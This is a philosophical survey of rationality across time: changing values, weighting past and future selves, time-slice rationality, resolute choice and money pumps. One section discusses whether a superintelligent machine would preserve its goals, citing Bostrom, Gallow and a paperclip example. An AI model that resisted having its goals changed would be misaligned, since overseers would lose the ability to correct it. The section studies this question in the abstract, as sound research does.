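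In the voucher game, suppose we halve all the later self's utilities. After a shift, skiing without the voucher is worth 100 to that self and the beach with the voucher 25. That self would still make the same choices alone. But weighting the two selves equally now gives averages of 50 for skiing without the voucher and 67.5 for the beach with it, so the group prefers the beach. We avoided this problem with the original figures only by assuming that a dollar means as much to one self as to the other.

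Pettigrew's manuscript discusses several ways to find a common scale. One is the Zero-One Rule, which in its usual form gives each self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. Applied to our four outcomes, it makes skiing without the voucher worth 0.4 to the group and the beach with the voucher 0.6. So the group again prefers the beach, although in dollars it preferred skiing. The rule gives every self the same range, so it can't represent you as caring more about your holiday after the shift than before. If you think one self can care more than another, this is a serious problem. Knowing all your future preferences wouldn't solve it, so it is separate from the worry about whether we can know our future utilities.

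Pettigrew thinks Fernando should act on his present values and opt in, but Burri objects that the part of Pettigrew's theory that sets out what rationality requires doesn't support this verdict. It requires only that the weights given to Fernando's present and future selves sum to one, so he may either opt in or stay out. If he now values the donation at 10 and the portraits at 0, and later values them the other way round, he should opt in when his present self has more than half the weight and stay out when it has less.

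Pettigrew accepts that there are few absolute constraints on the weights, but argues that some weightings are more reasonable than others. Drawing on Parfit, he holds that a self should have more weight the more closely it is connected to you now, through shared memories and similar values. This helps you avoid abandoning your values whenever another set would be easier to satisfy. He also gives some weight to past selves if you are justly benefiting from their sacrifices. For example, if Blandine pays for her physics degree with money she saved for a life in music, she might still have to give her old ambition some weight.

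Burri replies with the case of Fernanda, who has Fernando's values in reverse. She now wants to spend the money on portraits, but knows she will want to give it to charity when she retires. The argument from connectedness favors the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give more weight to her retired self's values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can allow this, since he doesn't claim to have listed every consideration that bears on the weights. But then the theory gives a person facing a hard choice some useful pointers without settling what to choose. Burri still recommends the book, on the grounds that no work in decision theory can do much better.

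This criticism also matters for diachronic misfortune. If Fernando can choose the weights, he can also choose whether his life went badly, unless all his selves agree. If each of them prefers one outcome to another, that outcome scores higher on any weighted average of their preferences. A misfortune on the stricter reading of "by your own lights" is therefore a misfortune whatever the weights.

Weighting selves by connectedness also brings back the conflict between them. You are usually more connected to your present self than to your self in forty years, so each self will tend to give itself the most weight, as in the case with weights of 0.9. Pettigrew accepts such unequal weights and argues that being exploitable doesn't make you irrational.

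### Two questions about well-being

Changing values make it hard to say not only which values should guide a choice, but also how well a life went for the person who lived it. *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* (Moreno 2025) starts from an example of Nagel's. When you are young you have an adventurous life and favour adventure, and when you are old you have a quiet life and favour quiet. Suppose your two selves rate the two periods as follows.

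| | Adventurous youth | Quiet old age |
|---|---|---|
| Young self | 10 | −5 |
| Old self | −3 | 7 |

The philosopher Krister Bykvist thinks that your well-being in a period depends only on the attitudes you have to that period while you are living through it. On this view, your youth scores 10 and your old age 7. Moreno argues that this view leaves out attitudes that matter and treats two questions as one.

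To find how well off you were when young, you should add up the young self's row, because a young person who hates the thought of a quiet old age has a real wish that will go unfulfilled. This gives 10 − 5 = 5, compared with 4 for your old age. To find how good your youth was for you, you should add up its column, which includes what you later thought of it. This gives 10 − 3 = 7, compared with 2 for your old age. Both methods give a total of 9 for the whole life.

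Bykvist objects that adding up rows can miss an obvious improvement. Suppose your young self rates youth at −2 and old age at 2, while your old self rates them at −4 and 4. Each self's row sums to 0, although you disliked your life when you were young and like it now that you are old. Moreno replies that the columns sum to −6 for youth and 6 for old age, so old age is better for you even though you are no better off in it, since your young self had better times to hope for and your old self has worse ones to remember.

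Moreno thinks Bykvist's view seems right because many of our attitudes to other times are only hypothetical. You may love grapes now and know that you will dislike them when you are old, but you probably don't care whether your older self eats them. You only know that you would enjoy some if you had them now. If neither self minds what the other does, there is no conflict, and each period should be judged by the values you hold at the time.

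Moreno's distinction is close to Bricker's point about dessert, and it helps with the contestant who went skiing. If you preferred the beach in Round 1 only in the sense that you would have enjoyed it more that day, going skiing didn't frustrate any wish you had, and you lost only $50. If you wanted to be at the beach however you felt later, you lost the $50 and also didn't get what you wanted. So we should ask what the earlier self wanted before we ask which self has authority, since the two selves may have nothing to disagree about.

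### Limits on how values may change

MacIntosh defends the view that only present values count by arguing that a rational person's values can't change in just any way. First, your preferences need enough structure to guide your choices. They must rank all the outcomes you might bring about, for example, and must not run in a circle. Once you have such preferences, you have reason to do whatever best serves them, and that includes keeping or changing the preferences themselves:

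- If keeping your values would serve them best, you must keep them.
- If changing your values would serve them best, you must change them.
- If it would make no difference, you may do either.

Changing a value can help you get what you originally wanted when other people respond to what you want. MacIntosh describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which you start out caring only about shortening your prison sentence, but others will help you do that only if you come to prefer keeping your agreements. Replacing your original desire is then the best way to satisfy it. But if your values affect only your own acts, MacIntosh says you should keep them, because you will be more likely to get what you now want.

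David Schmidtz suggests that people can also have reason to take on new aims to manage themselves. Someone whose only aim is to stay alive may get bored and careless, and so decide to raise children because being a parent would require them to look after themselves. MacIntosh replies that a fully rational person wouldn't be bored or careless while pursuing what they most wanted. In his view, the example shows how to make up for a weakness, not how a fully rational person's values would change.

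By these rules, the contestant in the Generous Game Show may have made a mistake we haven't yet considered, which is changing their preference. If they unconditionally wanted to go to the beach, keeping that preference was the best way to get there, so changing it was irrational. If they only wanted whichever trip they would like more at the time, the change didn't get in the way of what they wanted, and it was permissible.

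It is hard to blame the contestant on these grounds, because they didn't decide to start liking the slopes more. MacIntosh assumes that a rational person's values respond to reasons, but leaves open whether they do so through choice, habit or something else. Most of the shifts in Pettigrew's cases happen as people get older or adapt to the company they keep, and it would be implausible to call all of these irrational. MacIntosh's rules describe how a fully rational person's values would change, so they are of limited help to someone who expects their values to drift anyway.

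MacIntosh's rules also seem to make your present rationality depend on your past, because he says your preferences are permissible only if you reached them from your first ones by permissible steps. Two people with the same beliefs and desires today could then differ in rationality because of how they got there. A defender of time-slice rationality would deny this. Yet MacIntosh also argues that a value can justify your having it for as long as you have it. If that is enough, a new love of skiing justifies itself as soon as it appears.

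### Would a rational machine keep its goals?

Nick Bostrom argues that a superintelligent machine would probably try to preserve its goals, whatever they were, because it would be less likely to achieve them if it later wanted something else. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests this by imagining a machine whose desires are unknown and treating them as a random draw from all possible desires. The machine can keep its desires and later choose between *a* and *b*, or take on new desires that will make it choose *a*. Keeping its desires gets it whichever of two outcomes it now likes better, while changing them gets it a third outcome. Gallow shows that the machine is more than 50% likely to prefer keeping its desires. If it values each of the three outcomes independently, with the same distribution for each, the figure is two in three, because each outcome is equally likely to be the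 best and two of them require keeping its desires. Gallow calls this a bias and doesn't claim that it holds in every decision. For example, a machine that wants only to press a certain button as often as possible can't pursue that goal without giving it up if pressing the button changes what it wants.

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because doing so helps it achieve them. They argue that abandoning or changing a goal isn't a failure to take the means to it. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips drops that goal on Monday and makes none on Tuesday. On Tuesday it has no goal that requires paperclips, so it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has.

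An obvious objection is that the machine still wanted paperclips on Monday, when it decided to drop the goal, and could foresee that it would make none. If it rates Tuesday's outcomes by Monday's utilities, dropping the goal is a bad choice when it makes it, just as refusing to be bound to the beach was a bad choice by your Round 1 preferences. MacIntosh's rules would also require it to keep the goal. But the machine has no reason to keep the goal if it wants paperclips only while the desire lasts, as you might want dessert. Whether it would try to preserve its goal therefore depends on which kind of goal it has, and the requirement to take the means to your ends doesn't determine which kind that is.

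## Does misfortune show that rationality makes demands across time?

The contestant who went skiing without the voucher made a reasonable forecast in Round 1 and took the trip they preferred in Round 2. If they still seem irrational, the fault must apparently lie in how the two choices fit together. Someone who trusts that impression can use it to argue that rationality makes demands across time:

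1. Some people who suffer diachronic misfortune are irrational.
2. Some of those people break no synchronic requirement at any time.
3. Anyone who is irrational has broken a requirement of rationality.
4. Therefore, there is a requirement that you can break without breaking any synchronic requirement.

By Doody's definition, such a requirement is irreducibly diachronic. If the three premises are true, time-slice rationality is false.

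Hedden describes a possible exception to premise 3, though the premise sounds like a truism. Suppose Professor Procrastinate really is weak-willed. He was right to decline the invitation, but if weakness of will is irrational, he is irrational because he lacks the ability to control his later selves. We could rescue premise 3 by saying that rationality requires this ability. But whether you have the ability depends on what you are like now, so the requirement would be synchronic, and premise 2 would be false of anyone who lacked the ability. The requirement would also make nearly everyone irrational.

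### How much the impression proves

Premise 1 relies on our reactions to cases, and Hedden gives a reason to be careful with those reactions. An attitude isn't irrational just because you would do better without it. People with an inflated opinion of their talents tend to be happier, more motivated and more successful, but it isn't irrational to judge your talents accurately.

Our reactions to a short story also depend on details it leaves out. Someone who hears about the banana trade may assume you could have guessed that you would soon want the banana back. If you could have, your mistake was paying the first nickel, and the case doesn't support premise 2.

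We can work out when that first payment is a mistake. Suppose you now value the apple at 20 cents more than the banana, and *p* is your credence that your taste will reverse and you will pay to swap back. If your taste lasts, trading leaves you 15 cents better off. If it reverses, you end up with the banana and 10 cents less. You should trade only if

15·(1 − p) − 10·p ≥ 0

p ≤ 0.6

This makes premise 1 easier to deny. After a few reversals, someone who pays to swap fruit back and forth all day has good evidence that their tastes don't last, and once *p* is above 0.6 each new trade is a mistake when they make it. A person who denies premise 1 only has to excuse the early trades, when the reversals were still a surprise. They can avoid the seemingly absurd claim that the trader did nothing irrational all day.

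### A fault in the preferences themselves

Premise 2 is also false of anyone whose preferences were irrational at some moment. Hedden's example is a person whose preferences among three pies run in a circle. He suggests, borrowing loosely from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, that reasons support preferring one thing to another only if there is more reason to want the first. "More reason than" can't run in a circle, so reasons can't support all three preferences. We can see this from the person's preferences at a single time, whether or not they ever lose money.

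The contestant has no such circle of preferences in either round. But they would still be at fault under *preference uniqueness*, a principle Lenman reports from Hedden's book, which is that for any body of evidence there is only one rational set of ultimate preferences. If that is true, anyone whose values shift without their learning anything has irrational ultimate preferences either before the shift or after it. The contestant would then have broken a synchronic requirement in at least one round, and premise 2 would be false of every such case.

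In support of the principle, Hedden argues that facts about which moral theory is correct are plausibly knowable without evidence from experience, and that an ideally rational person is certain of everything knowable in that way. Such a person would therefore always know which of two completely described worlds was better, and would prefer it. Lenman doubts that there are many such facts independent of human nature, and objects that Hedden doesn't explain how anyone would get from the facts to the right preferences. The principle is especially hard to believe about holidays, since two people who know exactly how much fun each trip would be can surely differ over which they would rather take.

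Hedden also relies on Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his pleasures and pains, except that he never cares about those he will have on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he cares about them as usual. Lenman thinks this man seems irrational because his attitude changes when Tuesday arrives. But Hedden elsewhere treats instability as something like a poor memory, a disadvantage but not a failure of rationality. If Lenman is right, the example depends on the kind of diachronic judgement that Hedden rejects. Hedden could answer that the man is already irrational on Monday, when he would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. That answer seems right, but it counts only against very strange preferences, not against a new liking for skiing.

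### Why the past might not matter

If premise 2 is true of the contestant, a defender of time-slice rationality needs a reason to think that how the two choices fit together can't make the contestant irrational. The usual reason is *internalism*, the view that what it is rational for you to do depends only on your perspective. Hedden takes your perspective to be your present mental state.

He illustrates it with two hikers. Jane and her double have the same beliefs and desires, and each turns back at a fast-flowing creek. Jane could have crossed hers, but her double couldn't have. It would be odd to criticise Jane and excuse her double, since nothing in their minds distinguishes them.

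We can construct a similar case about the past. Two contestants in Round 2 have the same beliefs and desires, and both seem to remember resolving to go to the beach, but only the first made that resolution. If rationality required people to keep their resolutions, it would require something of the first contestant that it didn't require of the second, although neither could tell whether their own memory was accurate.

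A related argument is about whether a requirement can guide you. Doody points out that the advice "buy the winning lottery ticket" would make you rich if you managed to follow it, but doesn't help when you don't know which ticket will win. A requirement that refers to your past may be just as unhelpful, because you have to decide now and may not know what you did or wanted then.

This argument is weaker than the one from internalism. Hedden asks only that you *typically* be in a position to know what you ought to do, and people typically remember what they decided a few minutes ago. So a requirement to keep recent resolutions could guide you often enough to meet that condition.

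Podgorski sets out a further argument of Hedden's. A machine destroys a woman's body and creates two exact copies of her in different cities. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one copy, as both or as neither. But we can apparently work out what each copy should believe from the evidence that copy has now, without knowing whether the woman was that copy's past self. We would need to know this if rationality tied people to the attitudes of their past selves.

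A defender of diachronic requirements can reply that the requirements depend on whether later attitudes developed from earlier ones in the right way, not on whether they belong to the same person. Both copies' attitudes developed from the woman's. Hedden objects that this connection comes in degrees and that it isn't clear why it should matter to rationality. Podgorski answers that the connection matters if the requirements apply to mental processes, since a process is a chain of causally connected states.

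### Options as decisions

Even if we set these arguments aside, Hedden thinks that the contestant's better sequence was never something they ought to have chosen, because it was never one of their options. He sets three conditions on an option:

- You are able to do it.
- You believe that you are able to do it.
- Anyone with the same beliefs and desires has the same option.

Crossing the creek fails the second condition because Jane doubts that she can get across, and the third because her double can't. But both can *decide* to try, so Hedden holds that your only options are the decisions you can make now.

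He doesn't commit himself to one account of which decisions those are. On Bratman's account, you can't decide to do something if you believe you wouldn't carry out the decision. A puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka supports this. Someone will pay you a large sum if you decide now to drink a toxin in an hour, which would make you ill for a while. You get the money for deciding, whether or not you drink. But you know you will have no reason to drink it when the time comes, so it seems you can't sincerely decide to.

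We can apply this to the contestant step by step:

1. The better sequence was to put the voucher in box A and then take box A.
2. In Round 1, the contestant could decide where to put the voucher, but could not yet take a box.
3. They might have decided in Round 1 to carry out the whole sequence. But they expected to want the beach in Round 2, so they would have expected to abandon this decision and leave the voucher behind. Either they couldn't make the decision or it had a lower expected utility than deciding to use box B.
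4. In Round 2, the voucher was already in box B, so no decision could get them skiing and the voucher.
5. The better sequence was therefore not an option in either round, and in each round they made the best decision they could.

Hedden uses the same reasoning to answer what he calls the *No Way Out Argument*. At twenty, the Russian nobleman ought to sign the contract that gives money to the left. At sixty, he ought to give money to the right. But it seems that he also ought not to do both, since at both ages he would rather keep his money. On this argument, his preferences must be irrational because he can't satisfy all three demands. Hedden rejects the third demand, on the grounds that "ought" applies only to options and the nobleman never had the pair of gifts as an option at a single time.

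This doesn't excuse every nobleman who makes both gifts. Suppose he believes at twenty that he can settle both matters, but decides only to sign the contract and leaves the gift to the right undecided. He has made a mistake, because he could have decided to sign and never give to the right, which is what he most wants. But if he believes that nothing he decides now will affect what he does at sixty, deciding only to sign is as good as any other decision. He can then lose the whole $100,000 without ever deciding irrationally. Nobody concludes that two prisoners who betray each other are irrational as a pair, and Hedden thinks the same is true of the nobleman at twenty and at sixty.

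Hedden's argument depends largely on his third condition, which is a form of internalism. Someone who thinks that yesterday's resolution affects what you ought to do today can reject this condition, and Hedden acknowledges that externalists will be unsympathetic. So his account of options develops the case from internalism but isn't separate evidence for it.

Hedden's account is also compatible with one kind of diachronic requirement, to stick with earlier choices. In Round 2, the contestant could have decided to take box B. The requirement would apply to that decision, so it wouldn't matter that whole sequences aren't options. The account shows that we can't condemn the contestant for choosing the wrong sequence, but it doesn't show that they were free to ignore what they had chosen before.

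### Requirements on how attitudes change

Podgorski accepts internalism but thinks Hedden draws the wrong conclusion from it. He compares Hedden's argument to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. At each instant the arrow occupies one place, so it does not move at any instant, and Zeno concludes that it never moves. The mistake is to assume that whatever happens over an interval must also happen at some instant within it. Likewise, if a police officer shouts "Don't move!", you can disobey only over a stretch of time.

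Podgorski thinks that some requirements of rationality apply to processes such as reasoning, and that whether you satisfy them depends on your mental states while the process lasts. On his view, your perspective still determines what is rational, but it is your perspective over a period of time.

His best argument compares three women. In one world, a woman learns something and reasons from it to a new belief. In another world, a second woman learns the same thing and starts the same reasoning, but lightning strikes halfway through and makes her forget it all. Elsewhere, lightning puts a third woman into exactly the state the second had reached before she forgot, and the third woman goes on to form the belief. Between them, the second and third women go through every momentary state that the first does, but neither forms a belief in response to evidence. If forming a belief in response to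 evidence matters to rationality, we can't find everything that matters to rationality by looking at one moment at a time.

Lenman makes a related point about Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs and makes all her decisions at random and, by a fluke, always gets them right. She meets every requirement of time-slice rationality, yet she doesn't seem rational. Lenman suspects that Hedden loses something essential by treating how people reach their attitudes as a separate matter. Hedden considers whether there might be requirements on forming beliefs that derive from requirements on the beliefs themselves. That would preserve the spirit of his view, but he would need to explain how Professor Lucky breaks the derived requirements when she satisfies all the basic ones.

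Jennifer Carr objects that time-slice views let people discard evidence. According to Lenman, Hedden replaces conditionalization with the rule that your credences should always fit your total evidence at the time. Suppose you read a letter that proves a friend lied to you, and then completely forget it. Your evidence no longer includes the letter, so you satisfy the rule by trusting your friend again.

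A time-slice theorist can partly answer this. If you *choose* to forget, we can assess that decision when you make it, and Good's theorem suggests that giving up free information is usually a bad choice. But if you forget without deciding to, there is no decision to assess, and the theorist has to say you were unlucky.

Podgorski's case of Minnie suggests that lost evidence can matter even when nobody chose to lose it. Minnie usually breaks her promises, but superstition makes her keep any she makes on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and she promises to come to your party. You begin to form the belief that she will come, but just as you finish, you forget the date. Your remaining evidence suggests that she won't come. Podgorski thinks it was still rational to form the belief, because you were responding to the evidence you had while you were reasoning. A time-slice theorist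 could reply that you formed the belief blamelessly, but that it was unjustified from the moment you held it. That reply is plausible about Minnie, but it doesn't help with the lightning case, where no one's belief has to be unjustified at any moment.

These arguments give us good reason to think that some requirements on belief are diachronic, but it is less clear that they help us understand misfortune. If we extend Podgorski's view to preferences, we should ask how the contestant came to prefer skiing. They thought about how much fun the slopes would be, which is an ordinary way to come to want something. A requirement on that process would concern whether the new preference arose in a good way, not whether it matched the preference they had when they placed the voucher. So there may be diachronic requirements that the contestant didn't break.

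### Plans and predictions

Requirements on plans are a more promising way to criticise the contestant, since they concern whether later choices match earlier ones. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, describes how intentions help people over time. Ann intends to visit South Korea this summer. Her colleague Bob can arrange his holiday around hers, and she can stop wondering whether to go hiking in Sweden instead. Her intention can also help her resist the temptation to spend another summer working, which she knows she would regret. Her intentions would not have these benefits if she dropped them whenever she felt like it.

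Philosophers explain the requirement to keep an intention in different ways. According to Altner, Bratman and Richard Holton appeal to the practical benefits of being generally disposed to stick to intentions. Luca Ferrero treats planning as a division of labour, in which you deliberate at one time and rely on the result at another. John Broome relies mostly on synchronic requirements and defends only a minimal diachronic one, which makes it irrational to forget what you intended.

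Altner thinks that Broome's requirement is too weak and proposes another. Roughly, when you learn something new, you should reconsider an intention if and only if having that information when you first deliberated would have changed your overall assessment of what to do. For example, Ann should reconsider studying computer science if she chose it because she thought it would be an easy degree and then finds it very hard, but not if she already knew it would be hard.

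Altner doesn't discuss the game show, but we can apply the rule to a contestant who forms an intention in Round 1 to go to the beach. In Round 2, they learn that they would now rather ski. Whether they should reconsider depends on what they would have thought in Round 1 if they had known this was coming:

- If they wanted whichever trip they would like more at the time, they would have chosen skiing and put the voucher in box A. They should therefore reconsider, and they can go skiing without breaking the rule.
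- If they wanted to go to the beach however they felt later, the information would have made no difference. They should therefore keep their intention and take box B.

The rule therefore gives us a case in which going skiing breaks a diachronic requirement. But the contestant in that case differs from Doody's, who made a prediction and need not have intended anything. Without an intention, a planning requirement doesn't apply. We also can't extend the requirement to cover predictions. If you predict that you will overeat at a party and buy indigestion tablets, you aren't then obliged to overeat.

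A defender of planning requirements could accept that Doody's contestant is rational and say that we misjudge the contestant because we imagine that they have an intention. That would save the requirements, but the defender could no longer use this case to support premise 1.

### The case for resolute choice

Resolute choice might be another diachronic requirement. In the social-media case, a sophisticated chooser doesn't log on at all, while a resolute chooser logs on for five minutes and stops. Both always prefer five minutes to none, even at 1:05pm, so the resolute chooser does better by their shared preferences.

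McClennen's argument starts from this comparison. He recommends resolution whenever its result is at least as good at every time as the result of sophisticated choice. Resolution can then be what economists call a *Pareto improvement* among your selves at different times, making at least one of them better off and none worse off.

We can apply his test to the nobleman and the contestant as well, assuming that the contestant's preferences do shift.

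| Case | Result without resolution | Result with resolution | Is resolution better at every time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | no time online | five minutes | yes |
| Russian nobleman | gifts to both sides | gifts to neither side | yes |
| Generous Game Show | skiing without the voucher | beach with the voucher | no, only in Round 1 |

The nobleman would benefit at both ages from resolving to give nothing to either side. But a contestant who resolved to go to the beach would do worse by their Round 2 preferences, because by then they would rather ski without the voucher. They therefore have no reason to be resolute under McClennen's test. Although the contestant's case seemed to call for a requirement to be resolute, the social-media case and the nobleman's are better evidence for one.

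Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, argues that the case for resolution fails even for ordinary temptation. Thoma assumes at first that *instrumental rationality*, which concerns how well your acts serve your own ends, means acting well by the preferences you have when you act. On this assumption, logging off at 1:05pm is instrumentally irrational, because at that moment you prefer spending thirty minutes online to spending five.

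#### Choosing a way of deliberating

Gauthier tries to avoid this result by judging ways of deliberating rather than single acts. He starts from David Hume's example of two farmers who each need help with a harvest. Farmer A needs help first, but once his crop is in, he will have no reason to help Farmer B in return. B foresees this and doesn't help, so they both harvest alone. If A's way of deliberating made him keep his word, B would help him and both would do better.

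Gauthier's rule is roughly that you should keep an assurance unless keeping it would leave you worse off than if you had never given it. Applied to resolutions, the same rule implies that you should log off at 1:05pm, because you prefer five minutes to none, and without a resolution you would have had none.

Thoma objects that we can use the farmers' preferences to judge which way of deliberating is best because those preferences stay the same, whereas yours change. By your preferences at 1:05pm, the best way of deliberating is one that would have got you online and then let you stay for thirty minutes. Gauthier's rule was best by your preferences at 1pm, which you no longer have.

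Gauthier later pointed out that tempted people often still want to resist similar temptations in future. At 1:05pm, you may hope to log off promptly tomorrow. If you had to treat all such occasions alike, you might do best to resist every time. But Thoma replies that, by your preferences at 1:05pm, resisting every time except this one would be even better. A rule against making exceptions doesn't help, because you can want an exception to that rule too.

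#### Cooperating with yourself

McClennen compares your selves at different times to the farmers, which suggests a different argument, that your selves should cooperate as the farmers should. Thoma thinks the comparison fails however we understand the selves. If your 1pm and 1:05pm selves are like two people, the later one never agreed to anything. It is as if A came back from a break to find B had harvested half of A's field without being asked. A might think it kind to return the favour, but he wouldn't be acting against his own ends if he didn't.

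If the two selves are simply you at different times, you have changed your mind. Suppose A promised to help B, but B has since come to dislike A and would rather work alone. A has no reason to force his help on B. Similarly, you seem to have no reason to do what you wanted at 1pm if you no longer want it. Thoma doubts that two selves can be close enough for the earlier one's resolution to bind the later one, yet separate enough that the later one's preferences don't replace the earlier one's.

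This argument is persuasive if present preferences are the only standard. A defender of resolution could say that rationality also requires you to give weight to your preferences at other times. Thoma accepts that rationality might require this, but denies that instrumental rationality does, because you may not care at all about your preferences at other times. Resolution would then need a different defence from the one Gauthier and McClennen offer.

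#### When preferences misrepresent what you want

Thoma finally suggests giving up the assumption that present preferences are the standard for judging choices. Perhaps preferences only summarise your underlying desires, and can summarise them badly. If you cared throughout about getting your work done, but at 1:05pm lost sight of how much you cared, you should log off because that is what you really want. This explains why giving in looks irrational without appealing to a requirement of rationality across time. But if your underlying desires change, the original problem returns.

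There is one exception, which arises when your underlying desires permit more than one ranking of your options. Thoma thinks you may then have reason to stick to one ranking, because switching between them can leave you with something that is worse, on all of them, than something else you could have had.

This seems to fit the Generous Game Show better than anything else we have considered, although Thoma doesn't discuss it. Suppose your underlying desires never settle whether you should prefer skiing or the beach, but clearly favour having $50 more on either trip. If you stick to one ranking, you get your trip and the voucher. If you switch after placing the voucher, you get skiing without the voucher, which every permissible ranking places below skiing with it. A policy of sticking to one ranking is therefore better by a standard that doesn't change between the rounds.

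Even so, departing from the policy counts as irrational only if we judge single choices by whether they follow from the best policy. By Round 2 the voucher is already in box B, and your underlying desires allow you to prefer skiing without it to the beach with it. A time-slice theorist can therefore accept that it is useful to be someone who sticks to a ranking, but deny that you are irrational if you don't.

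### What each denial costs

A defender of time-slice rationality has to deny premise 1 or premise 2. Denying premise 1 means treating the contestant's loss as bad luck and explaining why it looks like something worse. Doody tries to explain this by appealing to our wish to look good to others. Denying premise 2 lets us agree that the contestant was irrational, but the only general way we have found to deny it is to accept preference uniqueness. That principle implies that Blandine, who used to long to play in a band and now wants to study physics, is also irrational unless she learned something that justified the change.

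Someone who accepts all three premises must deny either that your present perspective settles what it is rational for you to do now, or that this is all there is to being rational. Podgorski denies only the second claim, which is a small concession, but his requirements don't apply to the contestant. A requirement that did would have to make a preference from Round 1 count against skiing even after the contestant no longer had that preference. It would also treat two people differently if one remembered a resolution she had really made and the other had a false memory of making one.

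Altner holds that you are under more pressure to keep an intention the better you foresaw, when forming it, what might go wrong. A resolution to stop drinking, made after years of experience, might then reasonably constrain someone who now wants a drink. A slight preference for the beach, formed moments before a game show's second round, would constrain a later choice much less.

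## What money pumps and Dutch books show about changing values

If you think the banana trader is irrational, you can point to the ten cents as evidence. Philosophers have long argued this way against preferences that run in a circle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a dean with three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. You prefer full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank is worth giving up $500. But you prefer assistant to full, because $1,000 is too much to give up for the higher rank.

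In one *money pump*, you arrive with an offer of a full professorship. You slip the dean $20 to change it to the assistant post, another $20 to change that to the associate post, and another $20 to change it back to the full professorship. You now have your original offer and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

Your ranking of the contracts never changes. Gustafsson holds preferences constant in all such cases, and says the argument is aimed at their structure, not at any particular choice you make. In the fruit trade, by contrast, nothing is wrong with how you rank the apple and the banana at each swap, and your friend can profit only because the ranking changes. So even if a money pump shows that circular preferences are irrational, it doesn't follow that changing preferences are. We have to ask separately whether someone whose tastes change must lose money, and what it would prove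 if they did.

### Pricing the fruit trade

We found earlier that someone who values the apple 20 cents above the banana should make the first swap only if their credence in a reversal is at most 0.6. The same calculation, which is our own, works for any margin. If you value the apple *m* cents above the banana, each swap costs 5 cents, and *p* is your credence that you will pay to swap back, the first swap is permissible when

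(1 − p)·(m − 5) − 10·p ≥ 0

m ≥ 5(1 + p)/(1 − p)

| Credence that your taste will reverse (*p*) | Least you must value the apple above the banana (*m*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 cents |
| 0.2 | 7.5 cents |
| 0.5 | 15 cents |
| 0.8 | 45 cents |
| 1 | no amount is enough |

It makes no difference whether you judge a reversal by your earlier or your later taste, since it wastes the ten cents either way.

If you are certain that your taste will reverse, you should refuse the first swap however much you now want the apple, because you would only be paying to have it until your taste changes. Foresight therefore protects you from a sure loss, but you can still lose through bad luck. If the chance of reversal *p* is 0.2 and the loss *m* is 10 cents, the first swap has an expected value of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 cents, so you should make it, even though you will lose 10 cents one time in five.

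Your friend may know you well enough to be sure that your taste will reverse, even though you think it probably won't. The friend can then make a guaranteed profit from you, but that doesn't make you irrational. Rabinowicz (2000) points out in *Money Pump with Foresight* that anyone can lose to an opponent who knows more than they do. A money pump counts against your preferences only if you know as much as the exploiter and lose anyway.

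### When foresight doesn't help

The dean's scheme fails this test too. Suppose you know all three offers in advance. You can see that if you accepted the associate contract, you would then pay to get the full professorship back, leaving you where you started with $60 less. You would rather stop at the assistant post, so you pay $20 for it and refuse the associate contract. You prefer that result to the job you came in with, and the dean has not exploited you.

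Rabinowicz devised a scheme that defeats this defence. Suppose there are three rounds, and the dean repeats any offer you refuse. In the last round you will accept whatever he offers, because it is always a contract you prefer to the one you hold. Working backwards, you find that refusing once would only leave you with two swaps instead of three. Two swaps would give you the associate post for $40, and three the full professorship for $60. You prefer the full professorship even at the higher price, so you accept every offer and lose $60, even though you foresaw the whole scheme.

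This reasoning assumes that you would go on choosing rationally, and expect to, even after an irrational refusal. Someone who had just made one mistake might reasonably expect to make another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by reversing the order of the offers and letting any acceptance end the series. In the dean's office, it would go like this:

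1. The dean offers to let you keep the full professorship for $20.
2. If you refuse, he offers to exchange it for the associate post, free of charge.
3. If you refuse again, he offers to exchange it for the assistant post, also free of charge.

If you reached the last offer, you would take the assistant post. You prefer the associate post to the assistant post, so you would accept the offer before it. If you refuse to pay the $20, you will therefore become an associate professor, and you would rather be a full professor with $20 less. So you pay for a job you already had and could have kept by refusing all three offers. With a longer series of offers and a fee that drops by a cent each time, you would, by the same reasoning, pay more than a million dollars at the start.

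McClennen (2009), in *Exploitable Preference Changes*, argues that money pumps work only if you reason backwards from your later choices, and that there is no reason to think the conclusions of such reasoning are relevant when someone makes you offers like these. He concludes that people can drop certain standard axioms of rational choice without any practical disadvantage. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump makes this harder to accept, because it needs only a weak form of backward reasoning. People whose tastes change would also be worse off if they gave up such reasoning altogether, because it stops them from paying for an apple they are sure to hand back.

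#### A misfortune or a fault?

Foresight doesn't always protect you, but it doesn't follow that you are irrational. In *Money Pumps*, Sobel (2001) discusses George, a man with circular preferences who reasons backwards from his last choice. The ordinary pump can't hurt him, but Rabinowicz's ruins him. George would be safe if he could choose resolutely. Sobel thinks that lacking this ability, "though a misfortune, is not a fault".

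Rabinowicz agrees that the loss doesn't prove George irrational. We can assess an attitude by its consequences, but also by whether the person has good grounds for it. Circular preferences can have respectable grounds when you compare things in several ways. For example, suppose you like sweet coffee but can't taste the difference a single lump of sugar makes, and you prefer less sugar when two cups taste the same. You will prefer one lump to two and two to three, but three lumps to one.

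Gustafsson replies that George's circle of preferences prevents him from keeping his money. This is a reasonable answer about George, since he has the whole circle of preferences when he pays. But the argument then has little to do with value shifts. If George is at fault, we can find the fault in what he wants at a single time, as Hedden does when he argues that reasons can't support a circle of preferences. We can't find such a fault in what the fruit trader wants at any single time.

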